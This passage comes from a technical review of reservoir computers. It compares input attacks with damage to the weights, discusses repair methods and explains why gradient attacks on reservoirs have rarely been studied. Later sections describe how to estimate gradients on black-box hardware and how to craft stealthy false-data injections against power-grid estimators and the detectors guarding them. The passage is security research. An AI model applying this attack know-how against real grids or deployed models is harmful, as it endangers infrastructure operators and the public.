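
The method unrolls the network and uses limits on the slope of the activation function to search for the smallest $L$ it can prove. $L$ was about 1% above the largest sensitivity found by random sampling and a directed search for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones, so it overestimated the true worst case by at most those amounts. This is much tighter than POPQORN's results, but $L$ measures something different, the worst case over all inputs. The network may be far less sensitive around a particular input.

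Pal and Johnson describe a 2019 method by Akintunde and co-authors for closed loops, in which a recurrent agent acts on its environment. The method unrolls the network for a fixed number of steps and turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program becomes much harder to solve as the number of steps grows, and according to Ryou and colleagues, the method works only for ReLU networks.

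Hamelbeck and Schiffer intend their bound for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly makes a forecast, acts on it, and starts again from new measurements, so they include errors in the starting state. Their certificate covers each forecast separately. A proof for the whole loop would also have to account for how an action based on a wrong forecast changes the tanks and therefore the next measurements.

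## Damage to the network itself, compared with input attacks

A robustness certificate for limited input changes holds only while the network's weights remain as they were when verified, so it does not cover damage to the network or tampering with it. Some hardware reservoirs use memristors, electronic components that retain a memory of past currents, which can lose their connections after long use. An intruder with access to a model could also alter its weights on purpose.

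### One node lost out of a hundred

Cao and colleagues trained 100-node reservoirs to predict one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. Each reservoir had a spectral radius of 0.9, a leaking rate of 0.25 and 1,000 training points. After training it ran in closed loop, and its predictions at first matched the true series. The researchers then removed either one randomly chosen node, by setting its state and all its weights to zero, or a random 10% of the links. Removing a single node made the forecast depart from the true series. Because the damage was random, the experiment resembles component failure, and a deliberate attacker could do more harm.

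To repair the damage, they left the readout alone and adjusted links inside the reservoir by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck:

1. Pick 50 links from a permitted set and add a random number between −1 and 1 to each.
2. Run the reservoir and measure its error.
3. Keep the change if the error falls. If it rises, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger rises.
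4. Repeat up to 20,000 times.

The table gives mean squared errors after repair, averaged over 50 runs, for reservoirs with 10% of all possible links:

| Damage | Links that the repair could change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One node | Existing links of the lost node's neighbours | 0.345 |
| One node | Any existing links | 0.684 |
| 10% of links | New links only | 0.308 |
| 10% of links | New and existing links equally | 0.455 |
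| 10% of links | Existing links only | 0.590 |

Adding links also worked better than adjusting existing ones when removing 90% of the links split the reservoir into pieces. The error was 0.498 in the best case with added links, compared with 0.718 with adjusted links. When the removal left the reservoir in one piece, the errors were higher, at 0.818 and 0.898, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run.

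The repaired forecasts are still poor. If the series had unit variance, always predicting its average would score about 1. The score is also hard to interpret because the Lorenz system is chaotic. A small error grows by a factor of $e$ about every 37 of these time steps, so even a tiny disturbance would eventually separate the forecast from the truth. A second task avoids this problem because the network's errors don't feed back into its input. In this task, a fully connected reservoir received two variables of the Rössler system, which is also chaotic, and had to work out the third. After the reservoir lost one node, its mean squared error was 74.45, and the repair cut it to 12.75.

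Cao and colleagues call the adjustments minor because each round changes only 50 of about 10,000 links in a fully connected reservoir. But if the search accepted just 1% of its 20,000 proposals, it would make 10,000 changes in total. Each change could be several times larger than the weight it altered, because scaling such a reservoir to a spectral radius of 0.9 leaves hardly any weight above 0.16.

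The search also needs the correct series to compare with the forecast in every round, and a reservoir running on its own predictions doesn't have it. Cao and colleagues decided against retraining because it usually requires a lot of new data and operators may not have access to the system's internals. But their method also needs correct data, and it has to change the reservoir's internal weights, which often can't be changed in hardware. They don't compare their method with refitting the readout by ridge regression.

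They also tried to identify critical nodes in advance. For sparse reservoirs, they fitted straight lines relating the error after a node's removal to four measures of its importance: its number of links, their total strength, the share of shortest paths that run through it, and PageRank, which gives more credit for links from important nodes. The $R^2$ values ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, so each measure explained at most 12% of the variation, and the uncertainty on every slope was larger than the slope itself. They conclude that precautions are difficult because all nodes matter about equally. But the four measures ignore how active a node is and how heavily the readout weights it. Anyone with a copy of the model, including an attacker, could simulate the loss of each of the 100 nodes and rank them by harm, which takes far fewer runs than the repair.

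Removing links tended to lower the spectral radius, so the damaged reservoirs kept the echo state property by Cao and colleagues' criterion. The forecasts still failed because a damaged reservoir follows a different path from the one the readout was trained on.

### One neuron lost out of a thousand

Larger networks can be just as fragile. *Extreme sensitivity of reservoir computing to small network disruptions* (Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge, 2015) found that networks of 1,000 neurons did no better than chance after losing about 1.5% of their neurons or 0.5% of the connections between them.

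*Driving reservoir models with oscillations* (Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge, 2016), a longer paper, describes the experiments in detail. The internal weights were strong enough to make the networks chaotic. Training stabilized them through feedback from the readout in some designs and by changing the internal weights in others, so not all of them are reservoir computers in the strict sense. In one task, three designs learned to produce a jagged wave with an average error below 0.01. When the researchers silenced one neuron at a time, the average error rose to between 53% and 61% of the wave's amplitude. Another task required the network to stay quiet after a pulse and produce a peak one second later. Its timing was no better than chance once about eight neurons were removed. Larger networks were only slightly more robust. In one design with 10,000 neurons, silencing a single neuron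 still caused an average error of 0.5.

Most of the harm came from the change in the reservoir's path. On the timing task, the network could lose a fairly large share of its reservoir-to-readout connections before its performance suffered much, but removing 1% of the synapses inside the reservoir brought its error close to the maximum.

Small random adjustments to all synapses did much less damage than deleting a few, even when the total change was the same. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues explain this with the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Removing about 5% of the neurons left the eigenvalues as far from their original positions as those of an unrelated random network. Adjustments to all synapses had to reach 15 to 20% of the weights' values to have the same effect.

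The result depends partly on how one measures the change. The comparison kept the sum of absolute changes constant, so deleting 100 of 100,000 synapses counted as the same amount of change as altering all of them by 0.1%. Under the $L_2$ norm, the deletion is about 32 times larger. Random changes partly cancel, so the $L_2$ norm is probably the better guide to their combined effect.

Their remedy is to drive the reservoir with oscillators of different frequencies and to train only the readout. Two oscillators with periods of 400 and 500 milliseconds repeat their combined pattern only every 2,000 milliseconds, so a few of them can time a long sequence. Their signal comes from outside the reservoir, so it survives the damage and helps guide the reservoir back towards its usual path. On the timing task, the network could lose about 75 neurons instead of eight before its timing fell to chance.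 On the jagged wave, silencing one neuron caused an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.79 for the design with feedback from the readout. The tests left the oscillators intact, so the network may now be vulnerable to damage there instead.

### Refitting the readout after the damage

Removing nodes can even help if the readout is then retrained. In *Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing*, Haluszczynski, Aumeier and colleagues (2020) did this with 200-node reservoirs that predicted a slightly modified Lorenz system. They judged long-run behaviour by the correlation dimension, which describes how densely the predicted path fills space and should be 1.97.

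Removing the 10% of nodes with the largest readout weights raised the average forecast quality from 1.85 to 1.89 over 500 reservoirs. The 5th percentile rose from about 1 to 1.6, so the gain came mainly from the worst forecasts. Removing 30% left the average about the same, and removing 60% clearly reduced it. Reservoirs built with 180 nodes from the start did slightly worse than the originals, so the smaller size doesn't explain the improvement.

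Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also restored a damaged network's performance by refitting about 10% of its readout connections. This works because the damaged network follows a new path that repeats from trial to trial.

Sumi, Houben and colleagues (2025), in *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery*, refitted the readout of a simulated network of about 2,800 spiking neurons. The network's task was to tell three spoken digits apart, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. They modelled the network on a cell culture that grows along parallel tracks, then cut through the simulated network and treated neurons with severed fibres as dead. For 24 simulated hours after the cut, a learning rule strengthened or weakened the remaining synapses according to the timing of spikes.

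With a refitted readout, networks with tracks maintained their accuracy after three of the four kinds of cut. After the fourth, which ran across all the tracks, accuracy dropped from 66% to 60% and later recovered. With the old readout, accuracy declined over time even in undamaged networks, because the learning rule kept changing the synapses. Sumi and colleagues tested on the same recordings they trained on, so the figures don't show how well the network would recognise new ones.

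### Tasks, modules and plasticity

Some tasks demand less precision. When Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues had their networks store three bits, the networks kept much of their ability after damage. A readout that only has to distinguish a few resting states can tolerate a path that runs slightly off course, whereas a jagged wave depends on where the path is at every moment.

Dividing a reservoir into modules can stop damage from spreading. When Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues silenced a neuron in one isolated module, the other modules were unaffected. The benefit shrank as they rewired 1%, 3% and 5% of the connections to run between modules.

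*Computational Efficiency of a Modular Reservoir Network for Image Recognition* (Dai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar advantage for a modular reservoir of 1,488 spiking neurons that classified handwritten digits. Disabling 20% of its synapses reduced accuracy by 18%, compared with 35% for a non-modular network of similar size. With only 0.1% of synapses disabled, the losses were 3% and 9%. The test set had just 200 images, so the smaller figures are based on only a few errors. The modular network also had input connections designed to detect lines and circles, which may explain part of its advantage.

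*Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues, 2022) trained about 2,000 networks of six kinds to remember an object for one to four seconds, then removed connections at random. Two kinds, in which activity temporarily changed the strength of the connections during each trial, still performed well with as many as half of their connections gone. Plain RNNs with fixed weights degraded severely after losing 10 to 20%.

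LSTMs and GRUs also had fixed weights after training, yet they were the most robust of the six kinds of network across a wide range of settings, so temporary plasticity is not the only way to resist damage. The result is encouraging for trained LSTMs, but it covers only missing connections. A memory fault can also make a weight enormous. Flipping one bit of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format can turn it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

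### A closed loop that tolerates small weight changes

In a closed loop, the matrix that governs the reservoir is $W + W_{in} W_{out}$ instead of $W$, so training the readout moves the eigenvalues. *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make the loop unstable. In one 200-node reservoir trained on the Lorenz system, 23 eigenvalues ended up larger than any eigenvalue of $W$. The Lorenz system has three variables, so only three such eigenvalues are needed. The extra ones let small deviations fade slowly or grow, so the forecast can leave the attractor, the set of states to which the real system keeps returning.

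They choose the input weights from three eigenvectors of $W$, or more generally from any three-dimensional subspace that $W$ maps into itself. Feedback from any readout can then enter the reservoir only along those directions, so training can move exactly three eigenvalues and the other 197 stay small. For hardware reservoirs with unknown weights, the designer can estimate suitable input weights from the reservoir's responses to small test signals.

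Oishi and colleagues then added a random matrix whose largest singular value was 0.0001 to the closed-loop matrix and ran each reservoir for 5,000 steps. The forecast stayed on the attractor in 93% of runs when the designer knew $W$, in 87% when the designer had to estimate it, and in 26% with random input weights. The last figure is a poor baseline, because 10 of the 20 reservoirs with random input weights failed even without a perturbation. If all the successful runs came from the other ten, the forecasts of those ten stayed on the attractor in about half of their runs.

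The design still looks clearly better, but the test doesn't cover the loss of a node. In these reservoirs, with a spectral radius of 0.4, deleting one node's incoming links typically changes $W$ by about 0.4, which is 4,000 times the perturbation in the test.

### A reservoir with two nodes

A linear reservoir with two unconnected nodes is small enough to compare the two kinds of attack exactly. Let the nodes have memories of 0.9 and 0.5:

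$$r_{1,t} = 0.9\, r_{1,t-1} + x_t, \qquad r_{2,t} = 0.5\, r_{2,t-1} + x_t, \qquad y_t = 0.5\, r_{1,t} - 2\, r_{2,t}$$

With a constant input of 1, the nodes settle at 10 and 2, and the output is $5 - 4 = 1$. Deleting the first node leaves only the second term, so the output becomes −4.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.05. Raising the input from $k$ steps ago by one unit changes the output by $0.5 \cdot 0.9^k - 2 \cdot 0.5^k$. This is negative for the three most recent inputs and positive for earlier ones, so the attacker raises the output most by lowering those three and raising the rest. The absolute effects add up to 5.29, so the output rises by $0.05 \times 5.29 = 0.26$.

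Deletion does so much harm because the output is a small difference between two large terms. Readout weights of 0.05 and 0.25 would also give an output of 1, but as $0.5 + 0.5$. Deleting either node would then change the output by 0.5 instead of 4 or 5, and the worst input attack would change it by only 0.05. The two readouts respond differently to changing inputs, so one can't always replace the other. However, ridge regression penalises large weights, and a stronger penalty favours readouts with less cancellation. Haluszczynski and colleagues improved their forecasts by removing the nodes with the largest readout weights. Cancellation may explain this too, since their penalty was close to zero.

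A reservoir that is robust to node deletion isn't necessarily robust to input attacks, and vice versa. If 500 identical copies replace each node and split its readout weight equally, deleting one copy changes the output by at most 0.01, but the worst input attack still changes it by 0.26. Conversely, suppose both nodes have a memory of 0.5 and the readout weights are 100 and −99.5. The output is again 1, and the worst input attack changes it by only 0.05, but deleting the first node changes it to −199.

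### The two attacks to first order

For a larger reservoir, one can compare small changes of both kinds with the chain of Jacobians that carries an input perturbation forward. Take a tanh reservoir without leak. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the input, $\Delta W$ the change in the internal weights and $\Delta W_{out}$ the change in the readout. To first order, the final output changes by

$$\Delta y \approx W_{out} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_T \cdots J_{t+1} D_t \left( W_{in}\, \delta_t + \Delta W\, r_{t-1} \right) + \Delta W_{out}\, r_T$$

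A change in the internal weights acts like an added perturbation to the hidden state at every step. The same Jacobians determine how this perturbation and an input perturbation propagate to later steps, so a strongly contracting reservoir limits both. The backward pass that computes the input gradients also provides the vectors needed for the weight gradient, which combines the vector at each step with the previous hidden state.

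An input attacker can choose a new $\delta_t$ at every step but can reach the hidden state only through $W_{in}$. With one input and 100 nodes, the resulting push on the hidden state always has the same pattern across the nodes, and only its size and sign can vary. Altered weights can push the state in any direction, but the push at each step depends on the current state, and the attacker can't adjust it as the series unfolds.

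Small weight changes can have a large effect on the output. In the two-node reservoir, the derivative of the output with respect to the first node's memory is $0.5 / (1 - 0.9)^2 = 50$. Raising that memory from 0.9 to 0.905 moves the output by 0.26, as much as the worst input attack does.

The derivative poorly predicts the effect of deletions, as it does for links in an input graph. It predicts that setting the memory to zero while keeping the node will lower the output by 45, but the output falls by 4.5. An attacker choosing which connection to delete would do better to try each one.

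### Access, budget, duration, detection and repair

| | Input attack | Network damage |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the input data, usually with the model's weights or a substitute model | Control of the stored weights or the hardware, or no attacker at all if a part wears out |
| Usual budget | Largest change at any time step | Number of nodes or links removed, or total change in the weights |
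| Duration | Fades after the attack stops if the reservoir has the echo state property and receives true inputs | Lasts until someone repairs it |
| Detection | Usually no clean copy of the input for comparison | Comparison with stored weights, or a test sequence with a known response |
| Repair | Clean inputs | Restored weights, a refitted readout or adjusted links |

The budgets for network damage and input attacks have no common unit, but they can be compared by the size of the term each attack adds to the hidden-state update, which is $\Delta W\, r_{t-1}$ for network damage and $W_{in}\delta_t$ for an input attack. In the two-node reservoir, deleting the first node has the same effect as cancelling its input of 1 at every step, while the input attacker changes that input by 0.05. By this measure the deletion is 20 times as large as the input attack, and it moves the output 19 times as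 far. Much of the apparent difference between the two attacks therefore comes from the choice of budgets.

Network damage and input attacks differ more clearly in how long their effects last. Ten steps after the worst input attack on the two-node reservoir stops, the error has fallen from 0.26 to 0.04, while the error from the deleted node stays at 5. In a closed loop this difference can disappear, because the reservoir no longer receives true inputs that would correct its state.

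Damage to the network should be easier to detect than an input attack. In software, a checksum reveals any change to the stored weights. In hardware, the operator can replay a fixed test sequence. After a short initial period, a healthy reservoir with the echo state property responds to the sequence in the same way every time, apart from noise. An attacker who can alter the weights may also be able to alter the check, so the reference copy should be stored elsewhere.

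Repair can be simple if correct data are available. After the first of the two nodes is lost, changing the other's readout weight from −2 to 0.5 restores the output to 1 for a constant input. But the remaining node can't reproduce the original response to changing inputs, so on a harder task refitting would recover only part of the reservoir's original ability.

### Experiments that test both

None of these experiments compares an optimised input attack with optimised damage on the same model. Cao and colleagues left input attacks on reservoirs for future work. Dai and colleagues came closest, testing the same spiking reservoirs with noisy images and with disabled synapses. Both the modular and the non-modular reservoir performed well with 20% white noise in the image, but they differed widely when synapses failed. However, both disturbances were random, so the results are weak evidence about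 adversarial disturbances.

Kozachkov and colleagues tested their networks with missing connections and with random noise in the hidden state. The networks with temporary plasticity were more robust to missing connections than plain RNNs, but tended to be less robust to noise. This again suggests that the two kinds of robustness can diverge, although noise in the hidden state is not an input attack.

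To compare input attacks with weight damage directly, researchers would need to run PGD on the inputs of one trained reservoir, search for the most harmful changes to its weights, and match the two kinds of perturbation by how much they change the hidden state. They would also need to report results with both the original readout and a refitted one, since refitting can reverse the conclusion about damage.

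## Why gradient attacks on reservoir computers have been little studied

Several groups have removed nodes and connections from reservoir computers, but hardly anyone has run FGSM or PGD on the inputs. The opposite is true of neural networks in general, where many researchers have studied attacks on inputs and few have studied damage to the network's structure. Cao and colleagues draw this contrast at the start of their study of damaged reservoirs.

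### How thin the literature is

*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (Tariq, Talha and colleagues, 2025) describes its gradient attacks on a simulated quantum reservoir as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search in December 2026 found no other gradient attack on a reservoir. The search terms covered echo state networks, liquid state machines, photonic reservoirs and power grids. Other studies may exist, because the searches did not cover PubMed or the IEEE's library, where engineers publish much of their work.

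Reviews of the field hardly mention the subject. Singh and colleagues list seven limitations of echo state networks and eight directions for research, none of which concerns attacks. The closest is a warning that unfamiliar inputs can drive a reservoir into states it rarely visited in training, where the readout may extrapolate badly. An attacker would look for such inputs, but the warning is about data that drift over time. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney, 2024) reviews 23 tasks and measures, from forecasting the Lorenz system to recognising spoken digits, none of which is an attack. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers Jacobians, bifurcations and Lyapunov exponents, but has no section on security.

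There are at least five plausible reasons for this neglect. Most rest on well-documented facts, but the claim that those facts caused the neglect is an inference, because none of these researchers explains why the attacks are missing.

### Training without gradients

Someone who trains an LSTM already has software that computes gradients and needs only a few more lines of code to attack the network. Those who train reservoir computers may not have such software, because training an echo state network takes "neither backpropagation nor gradient descent" (*Data-driven prediction and control of extreme events in a chaotic flow*, 2022). Singh and colleagues count this among the method's advantages.

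This offers no protection. The internal weights are fixed during training, but the reservoir's state still depends smoothly on its input. For the leaky tanh reservoir, the derivatives for one step are

$$\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial r_{t-1}} = (1-\alpha) I + \alpha D_t W, \qquad \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t} = \alpha D_t W_{in}$$

where $D_t$ holds the slope of tanh at each node. An attacker chains these together backwards from the readout, as for any recurrent network. With 1,000 fully connected nodes, each backward step takes about a million multiplications, so a sequence of 1,000 steps takes an ordinary computer about a second. Jalan and colleagues already use Jacobians to study how reservoirs make predictions, so the mathematics is familiar in the field.

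Training a reservoir's readout by linear regression even makes it easier to poison the training data. An exact formula gives the readout's trained weights, so an attacker can differentiate it directly. Metattack, which poisons the training data of graph models, has to differentiate through 100 training steps.

A lack of gradient code is probably not the main reason so few people have studied these attacks. In 2019, Karim and colleagues used a student model to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient. Researchers could have attacked reservoirs the same way.

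### Hardware without a usable derivative

Many reservoirs are physical devices, made of lasers, memristors or magnetic components. Their builders don't need to know the internal weights, because they train only the readout, on measured responses. *Principles of Neuromorphic Photonics* (2018) counts it as an advantage that the parameters governing a reservoir's internal interactions need not be observable, or even the same from one device to the next. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) describes the internal dynamics of physical reservoirs as often opaque. An attacker who has no model of the device cannot write down the Jacobian needed for a gradient attack.

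This reason both helps to explain the neglect and gives some protection, since it rules out the simplest white-box attack. But an attacker who can send inputs to the device and read its outputs can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. Suppose the output has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a test change to one input shifts the output by 0.005. The attacker runs the device 32 times with the change and 32 times without it. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

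$$0.01 \sqrt{2/32} = 0.0025$$

which is half the shift, so the attacker gets its sign right about 98% of the time. FGSM needs only the sign. For a sequence of 100 inputs, this takes 3,232 runs, because the unchanged runs serve for all inputs. Photonic reservoirs can process about a billion steps per second, so the runs themselves would take less than a millisecond, although preparing the inputs and reading the outputs would take longer.

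The estimate assumes that the device's behaviour stays the same between runs, which isn't always true. In *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems*, Nakamura, Kubota and colleagues (2026) address both noise and fluctuations over time by averaging the responses of several devices. With tiny magnetic oscillators, this raised accuracy on an error-detection task from chance level to 99%. The same averaging would give an attacker a cleaner signal, so devices protected by their own noise may become easier to attack as engineers improve them.

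An attacker can also search for damaging inputs without using gradients. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes such attacks on neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations. An evolutionary search changed fewer than 1% of the input values and raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded. Neural operators aren't reservoirs, but the result shows that a model can be very fragile even to gradient-free attacks.

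The third option is to train a substitute on the device's inputs and outputs and attack the substitute. There is some evidence that imitation can work. *Using a reservoir computer to learn chaotic attractors* (2018) trained a reservoir to imitate an unknown chaotic system and used it to break encryption that relied on that system. To attack a physical reservoir, the attacker would instead have to imitate the reservoir, and perturbations computed on the copy would have to work on the device. Accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a copy can predict ordinary outputs well and still have the wrong derivatives.

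### Neurons that either fire or don't

Liquid state machines have a related difficulty even in software. A spiking neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the number of spikes unchanged, which makes the derivative of that number zero. *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) got around this for other spiking networks by introducing a way to generate adversarial inputs from a network's parameters without a difficult gradient calculation.

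Spiking may still offer some protection. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, for spiking networks trained with approximate gradients, the advantage of an adversarial perturbation over a random one grows with the number of nonzero entries in the input gradient. The paper suggests that sparse gradients explain why some of its networks resisted attack. Gradient masking could also be the cause, and ruling it out would require attacks that don't use the gradient.

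### What the field means by robustness

Reservoir computing grew out of neuroscience and machine learning, and physicists now do much of the work. They mostly ask how far ahead a reservoir can forecast, how much of its input it remembers and how well it copes with noise. When they test "robustness", they usually mean something other than resistance to an attacker:

- In *Metrics for spin-based computing*, it is stable performance despite manufacturing differences, noise and ageing.
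- In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026), which builds reservoirs from the wiring of a worm's 297 neurons, it is tolerance of different settings, tested on 96 combinations.
- In the review by Wringe and colleagues, the measure closest to robustness is the generalisation rank, which is meant to show how well a reservoir copes with noise.

According to *RECAP* (2026), most studies that use reservoirs for vision test them on clean images, without even systematic corruptions such as noise.

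One such measure, the generalisation rank, is a poor substitute for an attack. In one common version, researchers feed the reservoir small random inputs, between −0.1 and 0.1, record its state after each one, and count how many independent directions the states span. A low count is supposed to mean that similar inputs produce similar states. But the count does not reflect the size of the response, because researchers discard directions that are weak relative to the strongest. If a linear reservoir amplified every input 100 times as much, its rank would stay the same. The rank also does not account for the readout, so a reservoir whose states all lie along one direction gets the best possible score even if the readout gives that direction a very large weight.

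Another version feeds the reservoir sequences that start differently and end identically. The worm study used 300 ten-step sequences that shared their last three steps. A low rank then means the reservoir has largely forgotten the earlier differences. This is close to a test of the echo state property, so it doesn't measure the harm done during an attack.

These habits are well documented and probably explain much of the neglect. They do nothing to protect a reservoir.

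### Trust in random weights

Some researchers may have assumed that reservoirs are already safe. Singh and colleagues credit the echo state property with making reservoirs robust to moderate noise and input perturbations. Zhang and Vargas write that adversarial attacks on deep learning are among the problems that have renewed interest in alternatives such as reservoir computing. Researchers have had related hopes for optical hardware, and *ROPUST* (2021) proposed fine-tuning networks with photonic processors to make them more robust. This reason is more speculative than the others because none of this amounts to a claim that random weights stop attacks.

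The assumption would be wrong for a reservoir in software, because anyone who has the weights can differentiate the network, whether or not they are random. Keeping the weights secret only makes the reservoir a black-box model like any other. Because the weights are fixed, a successful perturbation still moves the reservoir's state in the same way after the readout is retrained, so retraining may not remove the weakness.

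### Few targets, and one with an obvious motive

Researchers tend to study attacks on products that people use. Singh and colleagues quote a 2024 assessment that reservoir computing still lacked both wide industrial adoption and a convincing "killer application" outside the laboratory. If a reservoir only forecasts the Lorenz system, nobody gains by making its forecast wrong. This probably explains part of the neglect, but it would not protect reservoirs used outside the laboratory.

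Power grids are an exception, because there researchers propose reservoirs as security devices. A grid operator estimates the state of the grid, $x$, from meter readings $z$. In a linear model,

$$z = Hx + n$$

where $H$ describes how the state determines the readings and $n$ is measurement noise. The operator finds the state that fits the readings best and checks what is left over, the residual. Suppose two meters measure the same flow and show 5.1 and 4.9. The best estimate is 5.0, with residuals of 0.1 and −0.1. Adding 2 to the first meter alone moves the estimate to 6.0 and the residuals to 1.1 and −1.1, which would look suspicious. Adding 2 to both moves the estimate to 7.0 and leaves the residuals unchanged. In general, an attacker who knows $H$ can add $Hc$ to the readings, and the estimated state moves by $c$ without any trace in the residual.

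Hamedani, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Applications of Deep Reservoir Computing in Cyber-Security and Wireless Communication*, tried to detect these hidden attacks with a reservoir made of one spiking neuron and a delay loop, using a small neural network as its readout. On a simulated grid with 34 meters, it averaged 94.6% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary spiking network. Only 20% of the samples contained an attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 80% accurate. The F1 score is more informative because it would be zero for such a detector. It was about 25% for the ordinary network and 78% for the reservoir.

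The attacker in this test knows enough to deceive the state estimator but doesn't try to deceive the reservoir. A real attacker trying to avoid detection would have reason to deceive both. In *Reservoir Computing as a Promising Approach for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, Peters and Sánchez-Gordón searched for research on reservoirs and grid security, and kept 15 of the 995 papers they retrieved. They found a lack of tests on real grids. They then compared seven detectors on 21 simulated scenarios, in which the attack was Gaussian noise added to between 20 and 137 meters. Independent noise almost never has the form $Hc$, so it can escape the residual check only by being small. Peters and Sánchez-Gordón acknowledge that their conclusions about robustness don't extend to coordinated or stealthier attacks.

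The reservoirs were also less accurate than conventional methods. An ordinary neural network reached about 99%, the best reservoir about 93% and the echo state network about 66%. The 66% figure is a poor measure of what echo state networks can do, because each sample was a sequence of only one step, so the network made little use of its memory. If conventional detectors are usually better, operators have little reason to install reservoirs, and researchers have less reason to attack them. However, one reservoir with a simple linear readout trained in about 0.02 seconds, which could appeal to operators of small devices in remote substations.

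For deep networks that do the same job, researchers have already asked what happens when the attacker targets the detector. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) deals with this problem, and *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) cites a 2024 attack called LESSON on deep networks that locate false data. The calculation for a reservoir would be much the same. If $p(z)$ is the detector's alarm score, the attacker looks for a $c$ that moves the estimated state as desired while keeping $p(z + Hc)$ below the alarm threshold. The gradient with respect to $c$ is

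$$H^\top \nabla_z\, p(z + Hc)$$

Every candidate automatically passes the residual check, so the attacker has to worry only about the reservoir.

Anand and Pappas could use PGD for their stealthy attacks because their forecaster consists of linear operations and smooth activation functions. A tanh reservoir with a linear or logistic readout is just as smooth. The spiking reservoir of Hamedani and colleagues isn't smooth, so an attacker would need a substitute model or a gradient-free search. Training data for a substitute would be easy to get, because both groups generated their data with MATPOWER, a public grid simulator. For a real grid, the attacker would also need to know its layout and typical loads, but anyone able to construct a hidden attack already knows $H$.

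## What theory and experiment show about reservoir computers under input attack

The formula for a reservoir's input gradient separates how long the reservoir retains a change from how strongly the readout magnifies it, and these determine how much harm an attack does.

### The input gradient of an echo state network

Suppose a leaky tanh reservoir reads a sequence up to step $T$ and the readout gives $y_T = W_{out} r_T$. Let $A_s = (1-\alpha) I + \alpha D_s W$ be the Jacobian of one step, where $D_s$ holds the slope of tanh at each node. The derivative of the output with respect to an earlier input is then

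$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \alpha\, W_{out}\, A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\, D_t W_{in}$$

The input weights spread a change in the input over the nodes, the Jacobians carry it forward in time, and the readout adds up the results. If the attacker can change each input by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in a single output is about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of that output's gradient with respect to the inputs. Under an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, it is about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's $L_2$ norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) use the exact version of this rule for linear models in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*.

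Researchers already compute such gradients for purposes other than attacks. Ozan and Magri (2024), in *Data-driven computation of adjoint sensitivities without adjoint solvers*, trained an echo state network on a simulated tube in which heat and sound reinforce each other. The tube's physical settings enter the network through its input channel, so the gradient with respect to a setting is a kind of input gradient. They used this gradient to find settings that make the tube quieter, and an attacker could follow it in the opposite direction. A version of the network with some built-in physics also reproduced the true system's gradients accurately. A copy trained on data can therefore match a system's derivatives as well as its predictions, which an attack through a substitute model needs.

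### What the echo state property limits

The echo state property takes effect only once the true inputs return, so it limits how long the damage lasts after an attack but not how large it gets during one.

If the largest singular value of $W$, $\sigma_{max}$, is below 1, one can also put a limit on the damage during the attack. Let the change at each step have an $L_2$ size of at most $\varepsilon$. However long the attack lasts, the output then moves by at most

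$$\| W_{out} \| \, \frac{\| W_{in} \|\, \varepsilon}{1 - \sigma_{max}}$$

where $\| \cdot \|$ is the largest singular value. The fraction bounds the gap between the hidden states, and the readout multiplies it. The leaking rate $\alpha$ cancels out of this bound, but it affects how quickly the gap closes after the attack.

A single linear node shows both effects. Let $r_t = (1-\alpha) r_{t-1} + \alpha (0.5\, r_{t-1} + x_t)$. If an attacker raises every input by 0.01, the state eventually rises by 0.02 whatever $\alpha$ is. After the attack stops, this increase shrinks to less than 1% of its size in 7 steps at $\alpha = 1$, but takes 90 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$. The 0.02 rise in the state changes the output by 0.02 if the readout weight is 1, and by 1 if the weight is 50. The node has the echo state property at both values of $\alpha$, and the readout weight doesn't affect it.

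Many practical reservoirs have $\sigma_{max}$ above 1, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Their states still stay between −1 and 1, so an attack can't move an output by more than twice the sum of the absolute values of its readout weights, but that limit is usually too loose to be useful. People normally choose the ridge regression penalty for accuracy, but it also affects security because it shrinks the readout weights.

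### One gradient step is enough for a random network

Random weights offer no protection in feed-forward networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1^\top x) + \dots + a_k \psi(w_k^\top x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

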